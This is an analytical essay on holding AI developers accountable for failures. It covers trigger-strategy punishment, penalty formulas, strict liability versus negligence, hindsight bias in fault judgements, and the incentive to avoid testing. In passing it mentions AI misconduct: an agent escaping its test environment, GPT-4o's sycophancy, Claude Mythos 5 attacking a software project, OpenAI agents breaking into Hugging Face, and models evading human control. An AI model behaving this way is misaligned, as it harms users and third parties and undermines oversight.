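Suppose, with invented profits, that each firm earns $10,000 a week while the cartel holds and $6,000 a week in a price war. A war lasts ten weeks. If nobody cheats, weak demand still pushes the price below the trigger in 2.5% of weeks. For firms that value next year's money almost as much as this year's, Green and Porter's formula simplifies to

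average weekly profit = W + (C − W)/(1 + F × L),

where C is the profit under cooperation, W the profit in a war, F the weekly chance that a war starts and L its length in weeks. Here the average is $9,200, so a ten-week war leaves a firm $32,000 below its average.

A firm that secretly overproduces for a week earns an extra $1,000, but it also raises the chance of a price war from 2.5% to 6%. That added risk costs it $1,120 on average, so it loses money by cheating. If price wars lasted only five weeks, the added risk would cost about $620, and every firm would cheat.

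Each firm can work out that cheating is unprofitable for the others too, so it knows that nobody has cheated. When the price falls, the firms know that demand was weak, but they start the price war anyway. By Bayes' rule, a low price can't raise the probability of cheating, because that probability was zero beforehand.

Each firm has a selfish reason to join a price war, because it would lose money by holding back output while the others expand. The group also can't skip a war, even when the firms are sure of one another's honesty. If they excused low prices in those cases, cheating would become profitable and they could no longer be sure. The rule makes cheating unprofitable without distinguishing it from bad luck, so honest firms go through price wars they did nothing to cause.

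In earlier models, firms could infer cheating with certainty from the price, so the threat of a price war always deterred it and they never had to carry it out. In Green and Porter's model, wars happen because the evidence is noisy. These wars cost the firms enough profit that the best agreement doesn't aim for the highest possible price. The firms accept somewhat lower profits in normal weeks, which weakens the temptation to cheat and lets them have fewer or shorter wars.

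### Evidence from railways and bromine

Economists have tested the theory mainly on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain between Chicago and the East Coast in the 1880s. In separate statistical work, Porter estimated that a price war started about once a year and lasted about ten weeks, close to the figures in the example above. The railways would then have spent about a fifth of their time in price wars while the cartel was working as intended. Green and Porter called this "presumptive evidence" that the railways may have behaved as in their model. Before their work, economists usually took repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept collapsing.

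Later work has cautiously supported Green and Porter's theory. Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel to compare two theories of price wars and look for signs of secret price cuts, and found "some support" for Green and Porter's predictions. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on grain markets and other transport rates. They found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets set off the unstable periods, while ordinary demand cycles did not. This fits the theory well because railways could allow for a seasonal dip but might mistake a surprise for cheating. *Price wars and the stability of collusion*, a study of American bromine producers between 1885 and 1914, also concluded that the industry's price wars were consistent with successful collusion.

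This evidence shows that groups can tolerate a rule that sometimes punishes bad luck, but it comes from small groups of firms that sold a simple product for years, set prices often and had a strong interest in keeping the arrangement going. The outsiders who judge AI developers have much less in common. Experiments on cooperation also suggest caution. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed such experiments in 1980 and concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to think others will cooperate too. A trigger strategy depends on that kind of understanding.

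### What it costs to punish bad luck

How much honest players lose depends on how well the bad outcome distinguishes care from carelessness. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies this kind of problem, and a simple version of its reasoning gives a formula for the loss.

Let p be the chance of a bad outcome in a year when the developer takes care, and q the chance when it doesn't. Carelessness saves the developer g a year, and careful cooperation is worth π a year before any punishment. Outsiders impose a penalty D after every bad outcome.

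A careless developer gains g but raises its expected penalty by (q − p)D. To make care worthwhile, D must therefore be at least g/(q − p). A careful developer still has a bad outcome with probability p, so it loses pD a year on average. With the smallest penalty that works, this comes to

p × g/(q − p) = g/(q/p − 1),

and the best payoff the parties can sustain is

π − g/(q/p − 1).

The ratio q/p is the likelihood ratio again. Here outsiders use it to calculate the cost of deterrence, without having to form an opinion about the developer.

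The table applies the formula to invented failure rates. Carelessness saves $5 million a year in every row.

| Yearly chance with care (p) | Yearly chance without care (q) | Ratio | Penalty needed | Average yearly cost to a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 20 | $53 million | $0.3 million |
| 2% | 6% | 3 | $125 million | $2.5 million (g/2) |
| 8% | 10% | 1.25 | $250 million | $20 million (4g) |
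| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | $250 million | $25 million (5g) |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 | $50 billion | $5 million (g) |

If care cuts the risk from 6% to 2%, the rule costs a careful developer half of what the developer would have saved by being careless. If care cuts the risk only from 12% to 10%, the rule costs five times that saving, and the parties may do better to accept some carelessness.

Outsiders can make the rule much less of a burden on careful developers by choosing which failures to punish. A model that writes malicious software for anyone who asks is a failure like the one in the top row. A jailbreak that took experts days to invent has a ratio close to 1, so punishing it burdens careful developers heavily and deters almost no negligence. When p equals q, no penalty works, because care makes no difference to the outcome.

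The formula holds only if the developer cares enough about the future, because the gain from carelessness comes now and the penalty comes later. The developer must also have enough to lose. In the bottom row, the careful developer's average cost is modest, but a company worth $10 billion can't pay a $50 billion penalty. Even the threat of losing all $10 billion would deter only carelessness that saved the company less than $1 million a year.

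Trigger strategies fail for catastrophes because they depend on repeated interaction, which may end after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or kills many people. Outsiders would instead have to punish smaller failures that carelessness also makes more common, such as an agent escaping its test environment without harming anyone.

### Moving business to a rival

The firms in Green and Porter's model have to punish everyone because the market price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces, and because they have no way to hurt one firm alone. The harm an AI model does can usually be traced to a single developer, which ought to make punishment less wasteful.

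*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which patient players can do as well with noisy evidence as with perfect evidence. Roughly, for any two players, misconduct by one must produce a different pattern of public results from misconduct by the other. The group can then punish the player who looks guilty by transferring some of that player's payoff to the others, which leaves the total unchanged.

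Suppose two equally good developers both take care, and each has an 8% chance of a serious failure in a year. After a failure, customers move $250 million of business to the other developer. Each developer expects to lose $20 million a year this way and to gain $20 million from its rival's failures. If one of them stops taking care, its risk rises to 10% and its expected loss rises by $5 million to $25 million, which cancels the $5 million it saved. A slightly larger shift would make care the better choice. The incentive is the same as in the table, but the $20 million a year is no longer a cost to the industry.

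In practice, some of the cost remains, because a rival may be short of computing power or its model may be worse for some customers. Developers would also profit from one another's failures, so they would have a reason to publicise jailbreaks of a competitor's model and perhaps to look for them. That could improve safety, but a company could also pass a working attack to people who would use it.

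Some harms also can't be traced to one company. An attacker may combine two models, as the testers of Claude Fable 5.1 did, or a downloaded model may do harm after strangers have retrained it. And if a terrible failure frightens people away from chatbots, careful developers lose customers along with the careless one, much as honest railways lost money in a price war.

Developers could also police one another as the railways did. Each would keep up expensive safeguards until something went badly wrong, and then all of them would drop the safeguards for a time. Dasdan argues that AI development can have the structure this requires, where each company gains by racing ahead but all would be better off with restraint. Dasdan gives an exact condition under which such an arrangement could sustain restraint, but leaves open what happens when there are false alarms. Railway price wars gave farmers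 cheaper transport, but if AI companies punished one another by abandoning safeguards, the public would suffer most. It therefore makes more sense for customers or governments to do the punishing.

### Whether customers would carry out the threat

Customers, however, may not want to punish a developer they believe was careful. If they think a failure was bad luck, they have no reason to expect the developer's next model to be any worse. A railway joined a price war partly to protect years of future profits, but a single customer gains almost nothing from keeping developers in general honest.

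*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses relationships of this kind, in which one side plans for the future and the other thinks only about the present deal. Short-run players do whatever suits them at the time, so a threat that requires them to make a sacrifice is not credible.

In *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004), two firms invest privately in quality, and customers see only the resulting quality, which depends partly on luck. Customers switch to the other firm when quality falls below a "tolerance level". If the two firms are equally good, a customer loses nothing by switching, so she can follow this rule even if she doesn't think the first firm did anything wrong. The threat of switching is weaker when switching is expensive. A hospital that has built its software around one model will not replace it just to enforce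 the rule.

Customers may also leave because they have changed their minds about the developer, which doesn't require them to agree on a trigger for leaving. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models a firm's reputation as the market's belief about its quality, which depends on its past investments. When customers learn mainly from bad news, as they do with rare safety failures, a firm with a good reputation has the strongest reason to keep investing because it has the most to lose, while a firm that customers already distrust has little reason to improve.

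Reputation is probably a more realistic account of how AI customers behave than a trigger strategy. But customers who leave because they now think less of the developer are inferring its quality from an outcome, and that inference can be wrong, which is the problem the trigger strategy avoided.

The lack of an agreed trigger matters too. Green and Porter assume that every firm sees the same price, and they think an explicit agreement is the most natural way for firms to settle on such a complicated rule. Customers, investors, journalists and regulators have no such agreement, and they hear about different failures. Their reactions could still add up to enough to deter carelessness, since a developer cares about its total expected loss, not whether its critics coordinated. But nobody can check the total. If it is below g/(q − p), a developer still gains by being careless. If it is far above,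 it may drive careful companies out of business.

A legislature could fix both the trigger and the penalty, for example with a set fine each time a model gives working attack code in reply to an ordinary request. But Green and Porter's results apply to industries that are stable over time, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and the chances of failure with and without care change each time. The legislature would therefore have to keep revising the figures.

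### Waiting for more evidence

A trigger strategy is less wasteful if outsiders wait before they judge. Pearce and colleagues concluded that, when monitoring is noisy and players are patient, reporting accumulated information sooner or letting players change their behaviour more often makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Outsiders can lower a careful developer's average cost by waiting until the end of the year and punishing only a high total of incidents. Suppose again that a careful developer averages four incidents a year, a careless one averages eight, and carelessness saves $5 million a year. If outsiders punish every incident, they need a penalty of $1.25 million each time, and the careful developer pays an average of $5 million a year. If they punish only a yearly total of nine or more, they need a penalty of about $42 million to make even slight carelessness unprofitable. But a careful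 developer has such a bad year only about 2% of the time, so it pays an average of $0.9 million a year.

This saving depends on the developer not knowing its own count during the year. A developer that has had one incident by October knows it will almost certainly stay below nine, and can take less care until January. AI companies usually learn of incidents before anyone else, so outsiders would gain less from waiting than the calculation suggests.

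*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds statistical testing into a repeated game. The players agree to choose among several moves with certain probabilities. Everyone sees the moves but not the probabilities, so one odd move doesn't prove that a player broke the agreement. Each player keeps testing whether the others' moves fit the agreed probabilities, and stops cooperating for good once there is enough evidence that they don't. If the players are patient enough, this sustains almost any outcome that is better for each of them than what the others could force on them.

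The paper compares two ways of testing, one of which, the "anytime" method, keeps a running score of the evidence. For the developers with four and eight incidents, the score could start at 1, double with each incident and shrink by 28% over each month. Outsiders punish the developer if the score ever reaches 20. A careful developer's score fluctuates, but its expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long outsiders watch. A careless developer's score reaches 20 after about two years on average.

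A developer can exploit this method by being careful first and careless later. After three careful years, its score will typically be about one fortieth. If the developer then becomes careless, the score will take more than four years on average to reach 20, and the developer can keep the money it saves in the meantime. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the anytime method deters players who deviate in the same way throughout, but not those who vary their behaviour over time.

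The "batch" method divides time into blocks and tests each one separately, so past good conduct doesn't count in a developer's favor. It can deter every pattern of cheating, but it no longer limits the overall risk of false punishment. For example, if a rule permanently punished any developer with nine incidents in a year, a careful developer would have only a 2% chance of being wrongly punished in each year, but an almost 50% chance over 30 years.

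Capitaine and colleagues compare their approach to anti-doping tests that track an athlete's blood values over many seasons, and to auditors who look for accounts that don't fit a company's past figures. The comparison fits AI less well, because an athlete's body stays much the same from year to year, while a developer may retire a model before anyone has two years of data on it. The proofs also concern players who see one another's actual moves, and an incident is a much less direct sign of what a developer did. But with AI, too, any rule has to give something up. Outsiders can promise careful developers a low lifetime risk of false punishment, or they can close the gaps that a cunning developer would use, but neither of these two methods does both.

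### Strict liability

Strict liability also skips the question of fault. The main practical difference from a trigger strategy lies in how the size of the penalty is set. Anyone who designs a trigger strategy has to estimate g, p and q. Under strict liability the penalty is simply the harm, H, and a developer that wants to save money will take care whenever

g < (q − p) × H.

This is Judge Learned Hand's formula, except that the developer does the arithmetic instead of the court. In the third row of the table, the developer will take care when the harm would exceed $250 million, which is also when care is worth its cost to society. The court doesn't need to know what options the developer had. Since the money goes to the victims, a payment after an unavoidable failure isn't wasted, unlike the profits lost in a price war.

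Gabriel Weil favours strict liability because he doubts that courts can name the precautions an AI developer should have taken. A developer that has to pay for harm regardless of fault will look for precautions that no judge or expert witness has thought of. It also has a reason to fund research into new ones, while a negligence court would require only those that a reasonable developer already knows.

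The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally that a negligence rule can lead people to do too much of a risky activity, even when they take due care. Suppose that every extra million conversations earn a developer $50,000 and cause $80,000 of harm on average, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of the harm, and a court would seldom question the expansion itself, so the developer keeps adding users. Under strict liability, it would lose $30,000 on each extra million conversations and would stop expanding.

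Ramakrishnan replies that this leaves out the benefits the developer does not capture. Suppose the users in those million conversations gain $100,000 beyond what they pay. The conversations then produce $150,000 in benefits and $80,000 in harm, so society is better off with them. Strict liability still stops the developer from offering them, because the developer must pay for all of the harm but keeps only a third of the benefit. A negligence court can take the users' $100,000 into account. Ramakrishnan considers this greater sensitivity to outside benefits one of the main advantages of negligence for models with so many different uses.

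Which side is right depends on quantities nobody has measured well. The reply is strongest for a free model that researchers and small businesses rely on, since its developer captures hardly any of the benefit. It is much weaker when a rival already offers something almost as good, because users gain little from one more model. Some harm also never leads to a successful claim, so even a strictly liable developer would pay for only part of the harm it causes, which partly offsets the benefit it fails to capture. A government could in principle subsidise the benefits and still charge for all the harm, but it would have to estimate those benefits, as a negligence court already does more roughly.

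Strict liability gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent disasters they could never pay for, although the legal scholar Renee Henson, whom Ramakrishnan cites, defends it for catastrophic harms from AI models. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer is worth $100 billion, and an $80 million precaution would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by $50 million, from $100 million to $50 million. The developer skips the precaution because it costs more than that.

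Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it has good reason to spend $80 million to avoid $100 million of expected loss. This advantage disappears if courts are bad at recognising care. It also disappears if the precaution costs $200 million, because neither rule then gives the developer enough reason to take it, although it would still be well worth it to society.

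Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done. A court would impose them when a model does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. This also solves the problem that a single final disaster poses for a trigger strategy, because the court would punish the developer after the limited harm, before any such disaster. However, to set the amount, the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been.

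### Fairness to careful developers

The better a trigger strategy deters carelessness, the larger the share of innocent developers among those it punishes. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careless, and the yearly risk of harm is 2% with care and 6% without. In an average year, 57% of those punished will have been careful. If the threat leads the 20 careless developers to take care, everyone punished after that will be innocent. Outsiders can't solve this problem by adjusting the strategy's parameters, because the threat works only if they carry it out.

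One defence is that the members of a cartel accept the rule and profit from it. A careful developer might accept a similar rule for AI if, without the rule, careless rivals would undercut it on cost or customers would trust no one. The developer in the second row of the table would pay $2.5 million a year on average, and trust in its products could easily be worth more. The defence fails for the developer that pays $25 million a year for the same result. It also assumes that someone asked the developers to accept the rule, or at least told them about it in advance.

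A better argument for compensation doesn't rely on the developer's consent. When a model injures someone despite every precaution, either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss, and neither is to blame. It seems fairer for the developer to bear it, however careful it was, because it chose to run the risk, keeps the profit when things go well and can spread the cost over millions of customers, while the victim may never have used the product.

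That argument justifies making a developer pay for the harm, but not fines far above the harm, a ban from government contracts or a public statement that the company was reckless. A construction firm that pays for a window its dynamite broke has paid a cost of doing business, and no one has to think less of it. A developer that loses its reputation after an unavoidable failure has suffered something closer to a false accusation. Outsiders who want to punish outcomes can avoid making that accusation by being open about the rule and calling the payment a charge for harm, not a finding of carelessness.

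Luck also distributes the burden very unevenly. With an 8% yearly risk and a $250 million penalty, about eight of every 100 careful developers would each pay $250 million in a given year, and the rest would pay nothing. A giant company can absorb that penalty, but a small one that took the same care may go bankrupt. Insurance would replace that risk with a yearly premium of about $20 million plus the insurer's costs. But if every developer paid the same premium, the penalty would no longer deter carelessness, since careless developers would pay no more than careful ones. The insurer would have to inspect its clients and charge the careless ones more. It would then be judging care, which penalties without fault were meant to avoid, but it would be a specialist and could demand access before any harm occurred.

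Capitaine and colleagues suggest that players who care about fairness may prefer the anytime method because it limits the risk of false punishment. An AI regulator could offer the same assurance by publishing its threshold and the largest lifetime risk of false punishment a careful developer would face. It could also punish only failures that care usually prevents, which would spare careful developers most false alarms.

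## How accurately courts, markets and the public judge fault

Punishing only careless developers is fairer than punishing every bad outcome, but it requires outsiders to recognise carelessness. In the earlier example, spending $5 million on care paid for itself only if outsiders judged correctly at least about 72% of the time. Psychologists, doctors and economists have measured how well people make such judgements in other fields.

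### What people think they could have foreseen

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Other groups did the same after reading that a particular outcome had happened, which was often untrue. The first group gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while students who read that the British had won gave them 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome thought it more likely than students who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

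Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds the students gave it, and the effect was larger when the outcome had seemed unlikely. That could easily make a careful decision look negligent. In the hospital example, two more weeks of testing cost $20 million and a successful attack would cost $3 billion. If the developer reasonably estimates that the tests would lower the chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points, they would prevent $12 million of expected harm. That is less than they cost, so the developer releases the model without them. A jury that doubles that estimate after an attack will think the tests were worth $24 million, which is more than they cost.

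Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Someone who reads a developer's old emails after a disaster may similarly pick out the one in which someone predicted it.

Later studies have produced mixed results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is a perfect relationship. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, lists a clear success with 890 participants and two failures. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant effect among 431 people in Brazil. The other has a similar subject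 and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data.

### The same precaution before and after a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a new drawbridge in winter, when ice or debris might jam under it and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

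Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 57% found the city liable for not hiring the operator.

The gap alone doesn't show which group was right, since people may also underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. But the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge, so an estimate below 10% was reasonable.

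The size of the effect is less certain, because with so few students the true gap could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students also decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof.

Most later research has also found that hindsight affects judgements of negligence. A passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* says the "overwhelming majority" of studies on such judgements have found this effect. One exception, the mock-jury study *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, is relevant to AI because it concerns defendants accused over someone else's crime, such as the parents of a school shooter. Knowing the outcome raised participants' estimates of its probability but did not change how negligent they thought the defendant was.

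### Rating a decision by its result

People can also judge a decision unfairly even when they know exactly how risky it was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias with 20 students who rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that 8% of patients die from. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

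Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.75 points. But the average rating after a failure was still positive, so on the whole people thought less of the decision without condemning it.

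Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. In their experiments, the participants already had all the relevant information. An AI developer's customers usually have very little, so they are right to let a harmful failure change their opinion of the developer. The more of the developer's safety file they have read, the less the failure should matter. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that American courts lack a consistent approach to using outcomes in this way.

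Outcomes affect punishment especially strongly. Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. When a flood killed three people, participants thought the flood had been more likely and considered the farmer more negligent. They also wanted to punish her more, but their changed views of the risk and her negligence explained only about a third of that increase. A large jury award may therefore reflect the severity of the harm more than the developer's carelessness.

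### What happened to 1,452 malpractice claims

Real courts have lawyers, experts and rules of evidence, which may correct some of these errors or add others. The best test comes from medicine. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) asked trained physicians to review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The physicians decided whether the patient had been injured and whether a medical error had probably caused the injury.

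Physicians who reviewed malpractice claims found an error in 63% of those that involved an injury. Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and in 28% of those with an injury but no error. Overall, 73% of claims ended as the physicians thought they should. In 16% of claims, there was an error but the patient got nothing, and in 10% the patient was paid although there was no error. Wrongful payment was therefore the less common mistake, even if hindsight led juries to blame some careful doctors. Plaintiffs won only 21% of the cases that went to trial.

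These figures also show how much outsiders can learn from the way a claim ended. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from the study's counts and shows the result of applying each to a defendant who starts with a 20% chance of having made an error, as in the earlier examples.

| How the claim ended | Share of claims with an error | Share of claims without an error | Likelihood ratio | Probability of error afterwards |
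|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled with a payment | 77% | 34% | 2.3 | 36% |
| Closed out of court without a payment | 23% | 66% | 0.35 | 8% |
| Patient won at trial | 43% | 9% | 4.6 | 53% |
| Patient lost at trial | 57% | 91% | 0.63 | 14% |

The first two rows cover claims that ended out of court, and the last two cover claims that reached a verdict. A settlement is weak evidence of fault because defendants often pay to avoid a trial. When Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia and four other families, outsiders learned little about how carefully the companies had worked. A verdict for the defendant is also weak evidence that the defendant was careful, since more than half of the patients with a valid claim lost at trial.

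If outsiders judged AI developers as accurately as this system judged doctors, spending the $5 million on care would save the developer about $5.1 million in expected penalties. That barely covers the spending, and only if every failure leads to a claim. Studdert and colleagues note that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue. If only one failure in five led to a claim, care would save about $1 million, and a developer concerned only with profit would not spend the $5 million.

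### How far to trust the malpractice figures

The 73% measures agreement between the legal system and the reviewing physicians, who could also be wrong. When a second physician reviewed 148 of the files, the two reviewers agreed only moderately on whether there had been an error (a score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed least about missed and delayed diagnoses. A medical error is also not quite the same as negligence, because a careful doctor can make a mistake.

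The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, because the files contained the result. The researchers told them to ignore it, but experiments on hindsight suggest that such instructions have little effect. If knowing about a payment made reviewers more likely to find an error, the legal system would look more accurate than it was.

The close cases suggest that this bias was limited. It should have been strongest there, because even a small influence could change a reviewer's judgment. But patients received payments in 52% of the cases that reviewers placed just below the line for an error and in 61% of those just above it. That difference would have been much larger if the reviewers had mostly based their judgments on the result.

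Earlier studies that Studdert and colleagues reviewed are less reassuring, with patients receiving money in 16% to 59% of claims without merit. AI cases may also be harder to judge than medical ones. Doctors follow established practices and keep notes on each patient, and a court can easily find other doctors to assess their work. Even so, claims in the Studdert study took an average of five years from injury to resolution.

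### Share prices after air crashes

Investors react much faster than courts. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) compared airlines' share prices after crashes that were the airline's fault with prices after other crashes. Prices fell significantly when the airline was at fault and did not change significantly when it was not, which suggests that investors can often tell a careless airline from an unlucky one.

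But a falling share price doesn't show that customers have made the same distinction. Investors may expect higher insurance premiums and legal costs even if every passenger stays. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that airlines lost an average of about 1% of their share value after a serious accident, much less than the accident cost society. They found little evidence that passengers stayed away.

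Investors have more difficulty judging fault after an AI failure than after a plane crash. Early reports of a crash may reveal bad weather or a pilot's mistake, and an independent inquiry later checks them, whereas an AI developer may hold nearly all the evidence about a failure. When the break-in at Hugging Face became public, investors could not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because OpenAI had not yet found the evidence. At a company the size of Google, a chatbot may also be too small a part of the business for its failure to move the share price noticeably.

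### Blame for AI failures

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants put less of the blame on the machine. If people judge chatbots the same way, a developer could benefit from pointing to a user's misuse, even when its own safeguards also failed.

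The participants in that experiment knew who had made an error, but someone judging a real developer usually has to infer carelessness from incomplete records.

A more ambitious study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), tried to assign responsibility across hundreds of real incidents. It started with 1,256 incidents from a public database, most of them documented by news reports. It used a language model to pick out those that happened at work and to identify the task and the AI system's traits, such as whether it was "practical" or "imaginative". Then 202 workers and 197 developers said which traits an AI system should have for each task.

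The researchers classed an AI system as misaligned if it had a trait that workers did not want and the incident would probably not have happened without that trait. They attributed the failure to developers if the surveyed developers preferred different traits than the workers did. By this rule, developers were responsible for 74% of the misaligned tasks, although the paper's own counts, 293 of 378, give 78%.

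The rule has a more serious problem than the arithmetic, because the surveyed developers may not have built any of the systems involved. Their preferences are weak evidence of what another company's engineers chose and no evidence of which tests those engineers ran. In one incident, a South African legal team filed a court document with cases that an AI research tool had invented. An outsider judging the tool's maker would want to know whether the maker had checked how often the tool invented cases and what it had told lawyers about the problem, and other developers' views on imaginative software are almost no help with either question.

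The rule can also clear a careless developer. Developer B ran only one short test, but the rule would not attribute the failure to B, because B surely wanted its model to refuse requests for malicious software, as its customers did. The rule can blame a careful developer too, if it tested two systems and chose the faster one when workers would have preferred the one that was easier to explain.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues came closer to evidence of fault when they read a tenth of the incidents in detail. In a case about Amazon's automated system for managing delivery drivers, they quote an engineer who said that the company, which built the system, thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". The 74% figure is better read as a measure of how often developers and workers want different things from AI than of how often developers are to blame.

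### Making judgements fairer

Warning people about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, does not seem to work. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge told one group of students that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. In that group, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard the trial without the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite three earlier studies in which telling people about the bias did not reduce it.

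Giving people a specific task may help more. Kneer and Skoczen had some participants estimate the risk before they learned the outcome and others think through alternative outcomes. Both methods reduced the bias somewhat, but having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked better.

For AI, that expert would ideally have written the estimate before the model's release, since an expert who writes one afterwards already knows what happened. An outside tester could record the chance of each serious failure and give the forecast to a court if that failure occurs. This would address hindsight bias but probably not outcome bias. Everyone who judged the heart operation knew that it killed 8% of patients, and they still rated the decision lower when the operation failed.

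The most direct remedy is to have reviewers judge the developer's work before they know the outcome. Courts could try this by splitting a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm, but jurors would guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong. It would be easier to withhold the outcome from expert witnesses, or from reviewers who work for a regulator or an insurer.

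Suppose a regulator collects the safety files for 20 model releases, two of which later led to serious harm, and removes everything written after each release. Reviewers rank the files by how much care each one shows. If both harmful releases rank in the bottom five, that is good evidence of carelessness, because chance alone would put them both there only about 5% of the time. If both rank near the middle, their developers were probably no more careless than the rest, though the whole industry's standards could still be too low.

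Hiding the outcome from reviewers works best for less publicised failures, because they would recognise a famous case from its details. Reviewers who don't know which danger to look for might also miss an important warning among thousands of pages, so they could record a first judgement, then learn the outcome and explain any change. Finding an ignored warning at the second stage is a good reason to change the rating, but a reviewer who finds nothing new and now thinks the developer "should have known" probably doesn't have one.

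A regulator can also reduce bias by setting the standard in advance. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, argue that an imprecise legal definition of negligence leaves judgements open to both biases. If the standard is a list of unacceptable practices, like the one Choi proposes, a court only has to check whether the developer did anything on it, and knowing about the disaster can hardly change the answer.

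Making the standard more lenient is less promising. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, modelled lawsuits against company auditors and found that capping damages or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not help. A judge who overestimates how obvious a danger was can also mistake ordinary carelessness for gross negligence.

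## How the search for fault changes what developers test and record

Developers know how outsiders judge them, and they can change what they test and record in response. OpenAI volunteered that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Anthropic had published test results describing milder forms of the behaviour that Claude Mythos 5 later showed when it attacked a real software project. Both disclosures count against the companies because they suggest that the failures were foreseeable, whereas a company that had never looked for such risks, or had not disclosed them, would be harder to fault.

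### The gain from not looking

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own models. Bad news about a product already drives customers away. The risk of lawsuits gives a company another reason not to investigate, because a test result can help a victim prove that the model caused her injury. The result can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

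Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden flaw that would cost the public $200 million. A $1 million study would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $50 million. The study and any fix would cost $6 million on average and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would run the study. But if victims could prove negligence only 20% of the time without the study, a developer that skipped it would expect to pay 10% × 20% × $200 million, or $4 million, and so save $2 million. Running the study and ignoring a bad result would not save the developer money, because victims could use the record to win almost every case.

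Developers have a poor defence if they claim ignorance of a well-known danger, such as a published jailbreak, but a much better one if few people have studied the danger. They therefore have the strongest incentive not to investigate the dangers that outsiders know least about. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI, because society relies on a few companies to find out whether their models might evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

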